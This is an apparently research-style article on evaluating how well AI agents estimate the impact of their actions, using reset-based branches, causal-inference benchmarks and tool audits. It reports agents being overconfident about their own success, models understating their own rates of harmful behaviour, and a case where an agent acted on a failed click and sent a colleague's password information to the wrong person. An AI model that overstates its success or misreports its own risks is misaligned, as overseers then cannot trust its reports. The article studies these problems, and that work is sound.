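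Clean-ups that delete only temporary files can serve as placebo tests for agents, because their true impact at 13:00 is zero.

The correct answer also depends on which cases are in the sample. It is $886 for LaLonde's men, $1,794 for the better-documented subset, and $306 for a smaller group that Imbens and Xu selected to resemble the men in the other survey. They selected people by characteristics recorded before the training, which is legitimate, but someone who chose the sample after seeing the later earnings could have produced almost any answer. Testers should therefore fix their list of cases before they run the branches.

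### Advertising on Facebook

Advertisers have far more data than LaLonde had, and they also have experiments with a carefully defined version of doing nothing. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes how these experiments work on Facebook. Facebook randomly assigns some users to a control group that never sees the campaign. Whenever the campaign's ad wins the auction for a space on a control user's page, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead. The control user therefore sees what they would have seen if the campaign had never run.

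"A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement" (Gordon et al., 2019) uses 15 randomized ad experiments at Facebook to check the usual alternative to an experiment, which is to compare users who saw an ad with users who didn't and adjust for the differences between them. In half of the experiments, this method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) repeated the comparison on 663 experiments, with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. They tested propensity score matching, which compares users who were about equally likely to see the ad, and double machine learning, which also predicts how likely each user was to buy. The table gives the median lift, where lift is the percentage by which the ads raised the rate of some action among the people who saw them.

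| Action | Experiment | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Facebook shows ads to the people it considers most likely to respond, and many of them would have bought the product anyway. Both methods attributed some of these purchases to the ads, much as an agent might attribute the noon job's deletions to itself. The adjustments helped in roughly four-fifths of cases, but not nearly enough. They worked better when few users would have bought the product without the ad, since there was less to correct.

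The experiments are also noisy. About a quarter of them had less than a 50% chance of detecting a 10% lift. But noise can't explain most of the gap, because the machine-learning estimate differed from the experimental result by a statistically significant amount in 75% of the comparisons.

Small effects look harder to estimate when error is measured as a percentage of the true effect, but large effects can look harder when it is measured in absolute units. For early actions such as page views, the typical error of double machine learning was 5,202% of the true lift in the experiments with the smallest lifts and 168% in those with the largest. In percentage points, the errors were 40 and 866. An agent that estimates an impact of 2 files when the truth is 1 has an error of 100%, but being off by one file would rarely matter. When the true impact is 0, the percentage error is undefined, so a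 test that includes cases with no impact has to report errors in units such as files, dollars or minutes.

### Real people with invented outcomes

*Do Contemporary Causal Inference Models Capture Real-World Heterogeneity?* (2024) points out that a trial can't check estimates for individuals, because that requires each person's outcome both with and without the treatment. Many researchers get around this by simulating the outcomes, which produces "semi-synthetic" data. *Automated versus do-it-yourself methods for causal inference* (2017) describes this approach as a compromise, in which the people and their characteristics are real and a formula generates the rest.

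The best-known example comes from Jennifer Hill (2011), who started with a trial of intensive childcare and home visits for premature babies. Hill removed the treated children whose mothers weren't white, so that the treated and untreated groups were no longer comparable, as is common in data collected outside a trial. She then used formulas to generate two test scores for each of the 747 remaining children, one with the childcare and one without. Researchers know both scores but give the method they are testing only one per child.

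Hill scored the estimates by the precision in estimating heterogeneous effects, or PEHE:

PEHE = √[(1/n) Σᵢ (τ̂ᵢ − τᵢ)²],

where τᵢ is the true effect for case i, τ̂ᵢ is the estimate and n is the number of cases. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Suppose two agents estimate how many files will be missing after each of four clean-ups:

| | Clean-up 1 | Clean-up 2 | Clean-up 3 | Clean-up 4 | Error in the average | PEHE |
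|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True impact | 9 | 0 | 4 | 3 | | |
| Agent A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Agent B | 10 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

Agent A gets the average exactly right but can't tell a harmless clean-up from a damaging one. Agent B always overestimates by one file, which is easy to correct. Agent B is therefore more useful to someone who has to approve or refuse each clean-up, while agent A is more useful to someone who wants to know the total damage over a year. Testers should report both the error in the average and PEHE. PEHE squared equals the square of the error in the average plus the variance of the individual errors, so the two figures together show how much of the error is a constant bias.

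Invented outcomes can favour some methods over others. Some methods predict the score with treatment and the score without it, then subtract, while others estimate the difference directly. If the formulas give every child the same benefit but make the scores complicated, estimating the difference directly is easier. In a widely used version of Hill's data, the score with treatment follows a straight line and the score without it follows an exponential curve. The difference is at least as complicated as the scores, so estimating it directly has little advantage.

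*Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2021) warns that comparisons between methods can mislead when researchers don't discuss the assumptions behind the data and which algorithms those assumptions suit. *Really Doing Great at Estimating CATE?* (Curth, Svensson and colleagues) examines Hill's benchmark and argues that semi-synthetic data, which need not resemble real data, can systematically favour some algorithms.

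*How and Why to Use Experimental Data to Evaluate Methods* (Gentzel, Pruthi and Jensen, 2020) tested seven causal inference methods on 37 data sets. The methods differed noticeably on data with invented outcomes, but performed about equally well on data from trials, simulators and real computer systems. A method may do best on invented outcomes only because it best fits the formulas used to generate them.

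The same thing can happen in an impact test if one language model writes both the world and the answers. Suppose a model plays the colleague who receives the reminder about the overdue report, and a copy of that model is the agent being tested. The agent can predict the colleague's reaction by working out what it would do itself, so it may outscore an agent that understands real colleagues better. Testers can have different models play the colleague and check whether the ranking of the agents stays the same. They should also get the correct answer by running both branches, not by asking the model that wrote the world what would have happened.

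### Computer systems run under every setting

The closest precedent for a reset-based check is Gentzel, Garant and Jensen's *The Case for Evaluating Causal Models Using Interventional Measures and Empirical Data* (2019). They ran the same job on real software under every combination of several binary settings, so they directly observed every potential outcome.

| System | Jobs | Settings varied | Runs needed to cover every combination |
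|---|---|---|---|
| Postgres database | 11,252 queries written by users of a public website | 3, such as whether the database has an index | 90,016 |
| Java | 473 open-source programs | 4, such as whether the compiler optimises the code | 7,568 |
| Web | Requests to 4,350 sites | 3, such as whether the request goes through an intermediate server | 34,800 |

For each run, the researchers recorded outcomes such as running time, memory use or the size of the result. To stop one run from affecting the next, they deleted compiled files between Java runs, left the database very little memory for storing earlier results, and tried to prevent web pages from being cached. These measures are less thorough than restoring a snapshot, especially for the web requests, which went to live sites that could change between runs. They also repeated the full set of runs several times because running times vary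 by chance.

The researchers used the data to test algorithms that learn cause and effect from ordinary records, in which each job has run under only one setting. To imitate such records, they kept one result for each query and hid the others. They chose which result to keep at random, with probabilities that depended on a characteristic of the query, just as a database administrator might choose settings to suit the queries. An algorithm then used the incomplete record to estimate the distribution of outcomes under each setting, and the researchers compared the estimates with the distributions in the complete record.

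Their measure was the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − P̂(o)|,

where P(o) is the true probability of outcome o under a given setting and P̂(o) is the estimate. Suppose that with an index 70% of queries are fast, 20% are medium and 10% are slow, and the algorithm estimates 50%, 30% and 20%. The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.2.

This measure compares distributions over all the queries, so an algorithm can score a perfect 0 and still be wrong about which queries the index speeds up. The complete record also contains the index's effect on each query, and a test of impact estimates should use these individual effects.

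Gentzel and colleagues also checked whether artificial data would have led to the same conclusions. They fitted a causal model to the results from each system, generated new data from the model, and tested the same three algorithms on the real and artificial data. For Postgres, the ranking of the algorithms changed, so even artificial data modelled on the real system was an unreliable guide to which algorithm worked best on it. Tests on real data with measured effects were rare at the time, and only six of 91 recent papers evaluating a causal modelling method included one.

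A small change would turn this into an impact test. An agent that proposes adding an index would first predict how much time it will save on a given query, and the testers would run the query with and without the index. The existing data are limited for this purpose. Nothing else happens while a query runs, so the agent wouldn't have to predict what would change without the index. The researchers also counted any query that took longer than 30 seconds as a failure, which was reasonable for their purpose but could exclude some of the largest effects, such as a query that takes 40 seconds without an index and one second with it.

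A randomized trial can partly substitute for running both conditions when nobody can do so. In their later paper, Gentzel and colleagues use a deliberately biased rule to pick a treatment for each participant, and keep only the participants whose pick matches the treatment the trial assigned. If the trial treated half of its participants, about half of them remain, and the treated and untreated groups differ as they would in ordinary records. The full trial supplies the correct average effect.

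### Developers who estimated their own speed-up

The estimates so far came from statistical methods. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which people estimated an effect on their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 experienced programmers complete 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. Before each task, the developer estimated how long it would take with AI tools and without them. A random draw then decided whether the developer could use AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the average results come to:

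| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 76 |
| Developers' belief after the study | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time and afterwards believed it had saved 20%, but it had made them 19% slower. The 95% confidence interval, from 2% to 39% slower, only just excludes zero.

Finishing the tasks barely changed the developers' minds, likely in part because they did each task only once and never saw how long it would have taken the other way. They couldn't repeat a task, because somebody who has fixed a bug remembers the solution. The trial can therefore show that their forecasts were wrong on average, but not which ones were wrong. A reset would let a coding agent do the same task both ways.

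The result doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) found that AI features made 96 Google engineers about 21% faster on one complex task, though with a wide confidence interval. The tools in both trials are long out of date.

A follow-up by METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% among developers from the original trial (confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% among new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls these data an unreliable signal of the current effect. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without it. The tasks on which AI helps most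 were probably missing, so the true time savings may well be larger.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speed-up of 12% on tasks for which developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall. This suggests that developers can at least tell which tasks AI will help with. They may be somewhat like agent B in the table of clean-ups, too optimistic on average but partly right about the differences between cases. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, though no trial has checked these answers. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group surveyed, possibly because they had the earlier result in mind.

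An impact test can lose its most informative cases, as METR's follow-up did. An agent may decline to give an estimate when it is unsure, or its action may crash the server, so nobody can count the files at 13:00. If the testers drop these cases, they remove the hardest predictions and some of the largest impacts, and the agent's score improves. Before running the test, they should decide how to score missing estimates and measurements. For example, they could treat a missing estimate as a prediction of "no difference" and count a crashed server as an outcome that the agent should have predicted.

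## How well agents predict the consequences of their actions

The developers in METR's trial knew their work well but misjudged how AI affected it. Researchers have asked language models to make similar judgments about what will change next in a simulated world, what a different action would have changed, how much an experiment will improve a result, and whether an agent will finish its task. None of these judgments is exactly an impact estimate, but two come close.

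### What a different action would have changed

The what-if questions described earlier come from WorldAgent-Benchmark, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues introduced in September 2026. Its six simulated worlds include a town just before an outbreak, a leaking space station and a spy network. A program called the engine stores the complete state of each world and updates it by fixed rules, with no randomness. The model controls one character.

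Besides predicting the changes before its next decision, the model submits a plan and predicts what will have changed 48 time units later. After milestones, and after every tenth decision, the model gets a what-if question about its latest action. The engine works out the answer as follows:

1. It starts from a copy of the state just before that action.
2. It replaces the action with another legal one.
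3. It replays any commands the model gave afterwards, without letting the model replan.
4. It compares the result with the actual world at the time of the question and lists every field that differs.

In the F1 scores below, answering 7 when the correct value is 8 counts as both a missed change and an invented one.

| Model | Changes before the next decision | Changes after 48 time units | What-if questions |
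|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 0.543 | 0.148 | 0.593 |
| Qwen-3.8-Max | 0.589 | 0.169 | 0.474 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 0.522 | 0.159 | 0.466 |
| Qwen-3.8 Flash | 0.414 | 0.145 | 0.423 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 0.352 | 0.156 | 0.405 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.547 | 0.225 | 0.397 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.494 | 0.143 | 0.323 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.276 | 0.087 | 0.232 |

Kimi K3 has the highest what-if score, but it comes from a single round of runs, while three of the other models completed five rounds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues treat the score as preliminary.

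The table only partly supports their conclusion that predicting what happens next and predicting what would differ are separable abilities. Across the eight models, the first and last columns correlate at about 0.68, so models that are good at one tend to be good at the other. Without GLM 5.3, the weakest on both, the correlation drops to about 0.37. The clearest exception is GLM 5.3 Flash. With explicit rules, it scored 0.75 on predicting the next changes in one scenario but nearly zero on the what-if questions. That could be a real gap in ability, or the model may have misunderstood the what-if questions.

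The what-if scores probably overstate how well these models would estimate their impact. A model has already seen what its action led to when it gets the question, so it has to work out only one of the two branches. An agent that estimates its impact before acting has to forecast both. The question is also about the latest action, so the branches have had little time to diverge. No model scored above 0.225 on changes 48 time units ahead.

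In other runs, the models took no actions and predicted how the world would develop, which amounts to forecasting a no-action branch. With explicit rules, the better models scored between 0.56 and 0.72. When the descriptions left out some of the numbers, all eight fell to between 0.03 and 0.15. They were much better at naming which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50) than at giving the resulting values. In the folder example, this is like knowing that a clean-up job runs at noon but not how many files it deletes. A low score on an impact test could therefore mean that the agent reasons badly or that nobody told it about the job, so testers should report what the agent knew.

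WorldAgent-Benchmark falls short of an impact test mainly because it compares the agent's action with another action instead of with doing nothing. Suppose an agent deletes 15 files from the folder at 11:00 and is asked what would have happened if it had moved them to an archive. At 13:00 the folder holds 81 files either way, and the archive would have held 15 more. The agent can answer this perfectly without knowing about the noon job, but it needs to know about the job to work out that deleting the files leaves the folder with 9 fewer than doing nothing would.

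The engine could run the right comparison. If the alternative action were always "wait", answering a what-if question would mean predicting the agent's impact over the same interval with the signs reversed. Because the engine is deterministic, such questions would still test only definite predictions, not probabilities or average effects.

### Comparing a change with no change

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, October 2026) uses the right baseline but a simpler environment. The test started from working solutions to eight machine-learning competitions. Three models proposed and then implemented changes, such as adding a second classifier and averaging its predictions with those of the first. The researchers trained each modified solution and measured its score.

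They collected 288 ideas and asked for half of them to make the score worse, so that the results would include both improvements and declines. Five models then received the existing code, its score, the idea and the exact edit, and predicted the new score. Only the edit could change the score, so doing nothing would have left it the same. The predicted score minus the existing score is therefore an estimate of the edit's impact, although the model was given the existing score and had to predict only the new one.

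The table gives changes in units of σ, the standard deviation of the real changes on the same task.

| Model | R² | Predicted change per 1σ of real change | Real change per 1σ of predicted change | Right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
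| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

R² is the share of variation in the predictions explained by the real changes. Bansal and colleagues conclude from the second column that every model underestimates large changes. When an idea improved the score by 2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2σ on average.

This doesn't mean that a reader should adjust the predictions upwards. A forecaster who is unsure ought to predict less extreme values than those that occur, because some of the variation is impossible to foresee. The third column, calculated from the first two, is more useful to someone who has only the prediction. For two straight-line fits to the same data,

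(slope of predicted on real) × (slope of real on predicted) = R²,

so for Opus 5.5 the second slope is 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. Each extra 1σ that Opus predicted went with only 0.8σ of extra real change. Its predictions were too small for the ideas that turned out to matter most, but too bold overall, and a reader should shrink them by about a fifth. The same two calculations would be useful for impact estimates, since testers who looked only at the most damaging actions would find that even a well-calibrated agent had underestimated them.

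The researchers ran each idea only once, so some of the measured change is random variation in training. This variation lowers R² and the slope in the second column, but doesn't bias the slope in the third. They also dropped 19 ideas because a run failed or a model gave no usable prediction, and those may have been harder to predict than the rest.

Prediction accuracy varied widely by task. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 for classifying toxic comments but 0.39 for identifying dog breeds, so accuracy in one environment is weak evidence of accuracy in another. The models' intentions also poorly predicted the effects of their ideas. Kimi K3 succeeded in 52% of its attempts to improve a score, and 27% of its attempts to worsen one improved it instead.

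### Forecasts of success

Agents' forecasts of their own success show how well they judge a long series of actions. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents greatly overestimated their chances on 100 programming tasks. The researchers collected forecasts before the work, when the forecaster could read the code but not run or change it, and afterward, when it could also see the finished solution.

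AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing scores 0.5. Lower Brier scores are better. The last column is the score for always forecasting the model's overall success rate.

| Model | Success rate | AUROC before | AUROC after | Brier before | Brier after | Brier for a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
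| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.20 |

All three models distinguished successes from failures slightly better before attempting the tasks than afterward, despite having less information beforehand, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% intervals are 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after. The agreement between models adds little evidence because they all worked on the same 100 tasks.

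Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution reassures the reviewer. In one case, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success beforehand and named a technical detail that would be hard to get right. After seeing the finished code, the reviewer raised the estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. Telling reviewers to look for bugs reduced their overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the forecasts by about the same amount for solutions that succeeded and solutions that failed, so subtracting a constant from every forecast would have worked just as well.

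No forecast in the table beat the constant forecast, so an impact test should include the average impact for each kind of action among its simple predictors.

Training can reduce much of an agent's overconfidence without teaching it much about its individual actions. Hathidara trained a small Qwen agent in ALFWorld, a text-based household where it finds and moves objects. At every step, the agent stated its confidence that it would finish the task, and training rewarded accurate estimates. Expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate across groups of forecasts with similar confidence, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

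Much of this improvement came from Hathidara's agent learning how rarely it succeeded. Only 5.7% of all steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agent's average confidence fell from 48% before training to between 8% and 16% afterwards. An agent that always gave its confidence as 6% would have had almost no calibration error. But the agent learned more than its low success rate. Of the early steps about which it was most confident, 49% belonged to successful attempts before training and 56% to 66% did afterwards.

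The agent improved mostly at recognising which tasks it would fail. It got no better at distinguishing a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, although a version trained in another text-based game improved at this in the first few steps.

An agent trained on impact estimates could end up in the same position. It might learn that clean-ups in a crowded folder usually do more damage than clean-ups in a temporary one, but still be unable to say which of two deletions in the same folder would do more damage. Someone choosing between the two deletions needs that comparison. Testers can measure this ability directly by resetting the environment to the same snapshot before each of several actions and checking whether the agent ranks their impacts correctly.

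### Imagining an outcome and testing it

Some agents choose an action by trying to predict what each option would lead to and then rating the options. Chen and Chen tested whether this helps by changing only the note that accompanied each option. They used 1,590 decisions in ALFWorld and three models, and a planning program identified the best choice.

The models chose correctly 8 to 11 percentage points more often when the notes gave the true next observation, but their accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.1 points when they wrote the notes themselves. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, predicted success for 86% of the impossible actions. The larger models recognised impossible actions more often, but mostly when they would have rated those actions last anyway.

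Over whole tasks, imagining outcomes raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 81.3% to 90.3%, even though two-thirds of the objects it expected to find, and went to look for, weren't there. A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen in each place raised the rate to 87.3%, two-thirds of that gain, so much of the benefit for this model came from restating known facts when it chose what to do. Gemma-4-31B gained 6 points from imagining outcomes but only 1.5 from the note, and the smaller gain could be chance.

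Asking an agent to estimate its impact could help it in the same way, by reminding it of the noon job just before it decides what to delete. Its decisions could therefore improve even if its estimates were inaccurate, so testers would still have to compare the estimates with the branches.

Assuming that an action worked is an especially important mistake when estimating impact, because an action that fails may have no impact. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MIRAGE-Bench*, collected cases of this mistake and saved the agent's context just before each one so that others could reproduce it. In one case, an agent tried to open a chat with a colleague, Mark, but the click did nothing. The agent carried on as if the chat had opened and sent Mark's password information to another colleague, Mike.

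An agent that can reset its environment can check such assumptions by acting, resetting and waiting. In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), people and models explored 43 small grid worlds with a reset button and a "do nothing" action. They then filled in hidden parts of a scene, spotted when a rule had changed, or worked towards a target arrangement.

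People reset at least once in every world. Claude 4 Sonnet never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds, and o3 never reset in 3. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of their previous sequence of actions, while models were more likely to do something different. Repeating a sequence with one change shows what that change does, so people seem to have been running something like an action branch and a no-action branch.

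Warrier and colleagues also report that resets and "do nothing" each made up 12.5% of people's actions, while for every model the two together made up less than 7%. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the shares count distinct actions, and each clicked position counts as a different action. Clicking in many places therefore lowers the share for resets, however often the agent uses them. The worlds also ran in real time for people and recorded "do nothing" whenever a person paused.

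People scored higher than the models on all three kinds of task. However, the human score for each problem was the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, whereas each model had one attempt. All five models are now outdated. The study also didn't test whether the resets caused the higher scores. To find out, testers could let an agent practise with resets in half of the environments before it makes its estimates.

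### Whether being the actor helps

An agent might predict its impact better than an observer could because it chose the action and may know what it will do next. It might also do better only because it has read the relevant files. Testers can separate these explanations by giving a second model everything the agent has seen, including the request it is about to make, and asking both for the same estimate. If the second model does equally well, the agent's accuracy came from what it had seen and not from being the agent.

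*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) uses a version of this control with an extra step. A model wrote a sentence and then judged whether its own temperature setting was high or low. The same model and other models also judged the setting as outsiders, from the prompt and the sentence. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) reports that self-reflection did not make the model more accurate, and that its answers followed the style of the text more than the actual setting. In an impact test, a fresh copy of the agent's model could serve as the outsider. This would separate the effect of being in the middle of the task from the effect of being the same model.

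A second model could do worse just because it is weaker, so *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tests whether a model has an advantage over a comparison model with nearly identical knowledge.

Most of this research concerns whether models can predict their own behaviour, and the results conflict. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers and found that they did better than other models trained to predict the same answers. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later objection that models are better at predicting models similar to them, and each model is most similar to itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found evidence of an advantage from self-knowledge, since models' explanations of their own answers were more useful for predicting their behaviour than explanations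 by other models, even stronger ones, that had given the same answer.

Other recent studies have found that models have little or no advantage in predicting or explaining their own behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about their own behaviour and about each other's. Each model then predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) found that a stronger Qwen model could explain a Llama model's behaviour better than Llama could, although another pair of models showed a self-advantage on one task.

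Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, ran a much broader test with nine evaluations and 12 model versions. They measured, for example, how often a model gave up a correct answer under pressure in each school subject, and asked it to predict those rates. The table shows how well different predictions correlated with the measured rates.

| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
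| The model's own, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's own, after seeing its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's, after seeing the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's own, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's, for "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Average of what other models predicted about themselves from the same questions | 0.35 |

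The predictions seem to reflect a general idea of how AI systems behave, to which the models added a bias in their own favour. Working from descriptions, they estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

Poor self-knowledge doesn't prevent an agent from estimating its impact if it stays idle after the action. If it replans, its impact also depends on its next steps, and these results give reason to doubt that it can predict those better than an outsider can.

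A capable model can predict the outcomes of actions better than the model that proposed them. Opus 5.5 predicted the results of the machine-learning experiments most accurately, although it hadn't proposed or implemented any of them. Kimi K3, which wrote a third of the ideas, was the least accurate. In Chen and Chen's study, notes written by Qwen3.8-27B improved Llama's choices by 5.0 points, while Llama's own notes didn't help.

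Authorship had no consistent effect on optimism either. Bansal and colleagues found that models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than other models were, with a difference of 0.01σ (95% interval from −0.06σ to 0.08σ). In a small comparison by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own solutions 23 points more likely to succeed than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's solutions 19 points more likely to succeed than its own.

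### What these results say about impact estimates

| Study | What the model predicts | Compared with | Does the world change by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues | Every field that would differ | Another action | Yes |
| Bansal and colleagues | Change in a score | No change | No |
| Kaddour and colleagues | Chance of success | Nothing | No |
| Chen and Chen | The next observation | Nothing | No |

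None of these studies has a model compare its own action with inaction in a world that changes by itself, but they do support two conclusions about how to run such a test. Measuring how well a model forecasts the next changes can't replace measuring how well it estimates its impact, because models rank differently on the two kinds of question. Evaluators also need to compare an agent's estimates with an outside model's before crediting the agent with special knowledge of its own actions.

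Agents are overconfident about succeeding, but concluding that they therefore overstate their impact would be extrapolation. An agent that doesn't know about the noon job will overstate how many files its deletion removes, but one that doesn't know a program needs those files will understate the consequences. The favourable bias that Blandfort and Pawar found might lead agents to overstate their success and understate damage, though nobody in these studies measured either tendency in impact estimates.

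The size of the errors may not carry over either. WorldAgent-Benchmark mostly tested smaller, cheaper models, and the programming agents that overestimated their success are now outdated. Bansal and colleagues tested much more recent models, but on small problems where every run took less than 15 minutes and the prompt included the outcome of doing nothing. A direct test could use the WorldAgent scenarios with "wait" as the alternative and ask the agent to estimate its impact before it sees any result. Giving half the agents the forecast for the no-action branch would show how much of their error comes from not knowing what would have happened without them.

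## What a simulated environment can show about real use

So far, an impact estimate has counted as correct if it matched the difference between two branches in a test environment. But people who rely on the estimate want to know what the action will do to their own files, customers or patients. Whether a good score carries over to real use depends on the test environment's fidelity, meaning how closely its responses match those of the real environment.

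### Which errors cancel

Let S(1) and S(0) be the outcomes of the action and no-action branches in the simulation, and R(1) and R(0) the outcomes in real use. The simulated effect differs from the real one by

[S(1) − S(0)] − [R(1) − R(0)] = [S(1) − R(1)] − [S(0) − R(0)].

The error in the simulated effect is therefore the error in the action branch minus the error in the no-action branch. Suppose the testers build three simulated versions of the colleague who owes the overdue report:

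| Colleague | With reminder | Without | Effect | Error in effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 60% | 40% | 20 points | |
| Simulated, a bit too punctual | 70% | 50% | 20 points | 0 |
| Simulated, too easily persuaded | 90% | 40% | 50 points | +30 |
| Simulated, almost always on time | 98% | 95% | 3 points | −17 |

The first simulated colleague is wrong by 10 points in both branches, so the errors cancel. The second is accurate until the agent acts, and then overreacts. The no-action branch has no error to offset this, so the measured effect is off by the full 30 points. The third colleague shows that a general fault doesn't always cancel. They deliver 95% of reports unprompted, so a reminder can barely raise that rate, however realistic their reaction to it.

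An agent's error in real use has two parts:

estimate − real effect = (estimate − simulated effect) + (simulated effect − real effect).

A reset test measures only the first part. With the easily persuaded colleague, an agent that estimates 50 points gets a perfect score but would be off by 30 in a real office. An agent that estimates 20 would be right in the office but off by 30 in the test.

### A world that stands still

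Many test environments change only when the agent acts. If the testers copy the folder of 100 files but leave out the noon job, the branches compare like this at 13:00:

| | Agent deletes 15 files | Agent does nothing | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real folder | 81 | 90 | −9 |
| Copy without the noon job | 85 | 100 | −15 |

The copy has 4 files too many in one branch and 10 too many in the other, so the effect measured in it is off by 6 files. The agent can also get a perfect score by counting its own deletions, so the test doesn't measure how well it forecasts what would have happened anyway, which is often the harder part of an impact estimate.

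Adding a noon job to the simulated environment helps only if the job resembles those on real machines and the agent can find out about it in similar ways. If a file called "schedule" describes the job in one sentence, the test is whether the agent reads that file. In a real office, the job might be a line in a script that somebody wrote years ago.

### Tools that don't do what they report

Some errors come from the simulated tools themselves. In the September 2026 audit mentioned earlier, Bellibatlu and colleagues treated each tool's documentation as a contract. They took a snapshot, called the tool, took another snapshot, and checked whether the promised changes had happened and whether the tool had refused the calls it was supposed to refuse. They examined 34 state-changing tools in four benchmarks and confirmed seven tool defects. They also confirmed one fault in how a benchmark grades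 its tasks. They define six classes of tool defect:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example found |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool reports a change it didn't make | Writes to patient records in MedAgentBench |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts when it should refuse | tau2-bench adds data to a suspended phone line and bills for it |
| Ignored argument | The tool drops part of the request | AgentDojo books a rental car without storing the end time |
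| Partial effect | The tool makes only some of the promised changes | tau2-bench cancels a flight booking without releasing the seats |
| Invariant break | Permitted calls lead to a state that should be impossible | None |
| Reset leak | The state after a reset differs from the original | None |

No resets failed, but this is weak evidence that resets are safe. The audit's software rebuilt each environment from scratch, and none of the audited tool files contained a function for restoring a saved state, so there was little that could fail.

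The flight booking shows how such a defect enters the identity. In one check, a flight had no free seats after a cancellation with the original tool and 3 free seats with a repaired one. Both versions give the same result if the agent does nothing. An agent's estimate of "3 more free seats than if I hadn't cancelled" would therefore be wrong in the benchmark, although it would be correct for a real airline.

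It is hard to say how common these defects are. Bellibatlu and colleagues chose two of the benchmarks because they already knew of defects in them. They audited every state-changing tool only in AgentDojo, where at least 5 of the 25 did not behave as documented. The true number could be higher, because their checker caught only 11 of the 44 planted faults they could score.

The defects may matter more for impact tests than for the benchmarks' original purpose. None of the reference solutions triggers either tau2-bench defect, since solving the tasks competently doesn't require adding data to a suspended line. But the actions whose impact people most want to predict include unusual ones that no reference solution contains. When the researchers built 1,120 sequences that triggered the phone-line defect, the benchmark gave them all full marks with the faulty tool and failed them all with the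 repaired one.

### A clinic where nothing is written down

MedAgentBench is the clearest case. It gives an agent a simulated health-record system, where it can look up patients and send requests to change their records. When the agent sends a change, the system replies that it accepted and executed the request, but no code in the benchmark makes the change. Its developers chose this simplification and described it in their paper, but nothing the agent reads mentions it.

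The grading misses the problem because it relies on the same message as evidence. Of the 150 tasks that call for a change, the grader scores 60 from the transcript alone. For the other 90, it also checks the stored records, but it still scores the change from the transcript and never reads the new entry back. The published success rates on these tasks, which go up to 71%, therefore measure how often an agent sent a correct request. That may be a good measure of whether the agent knows what to write.

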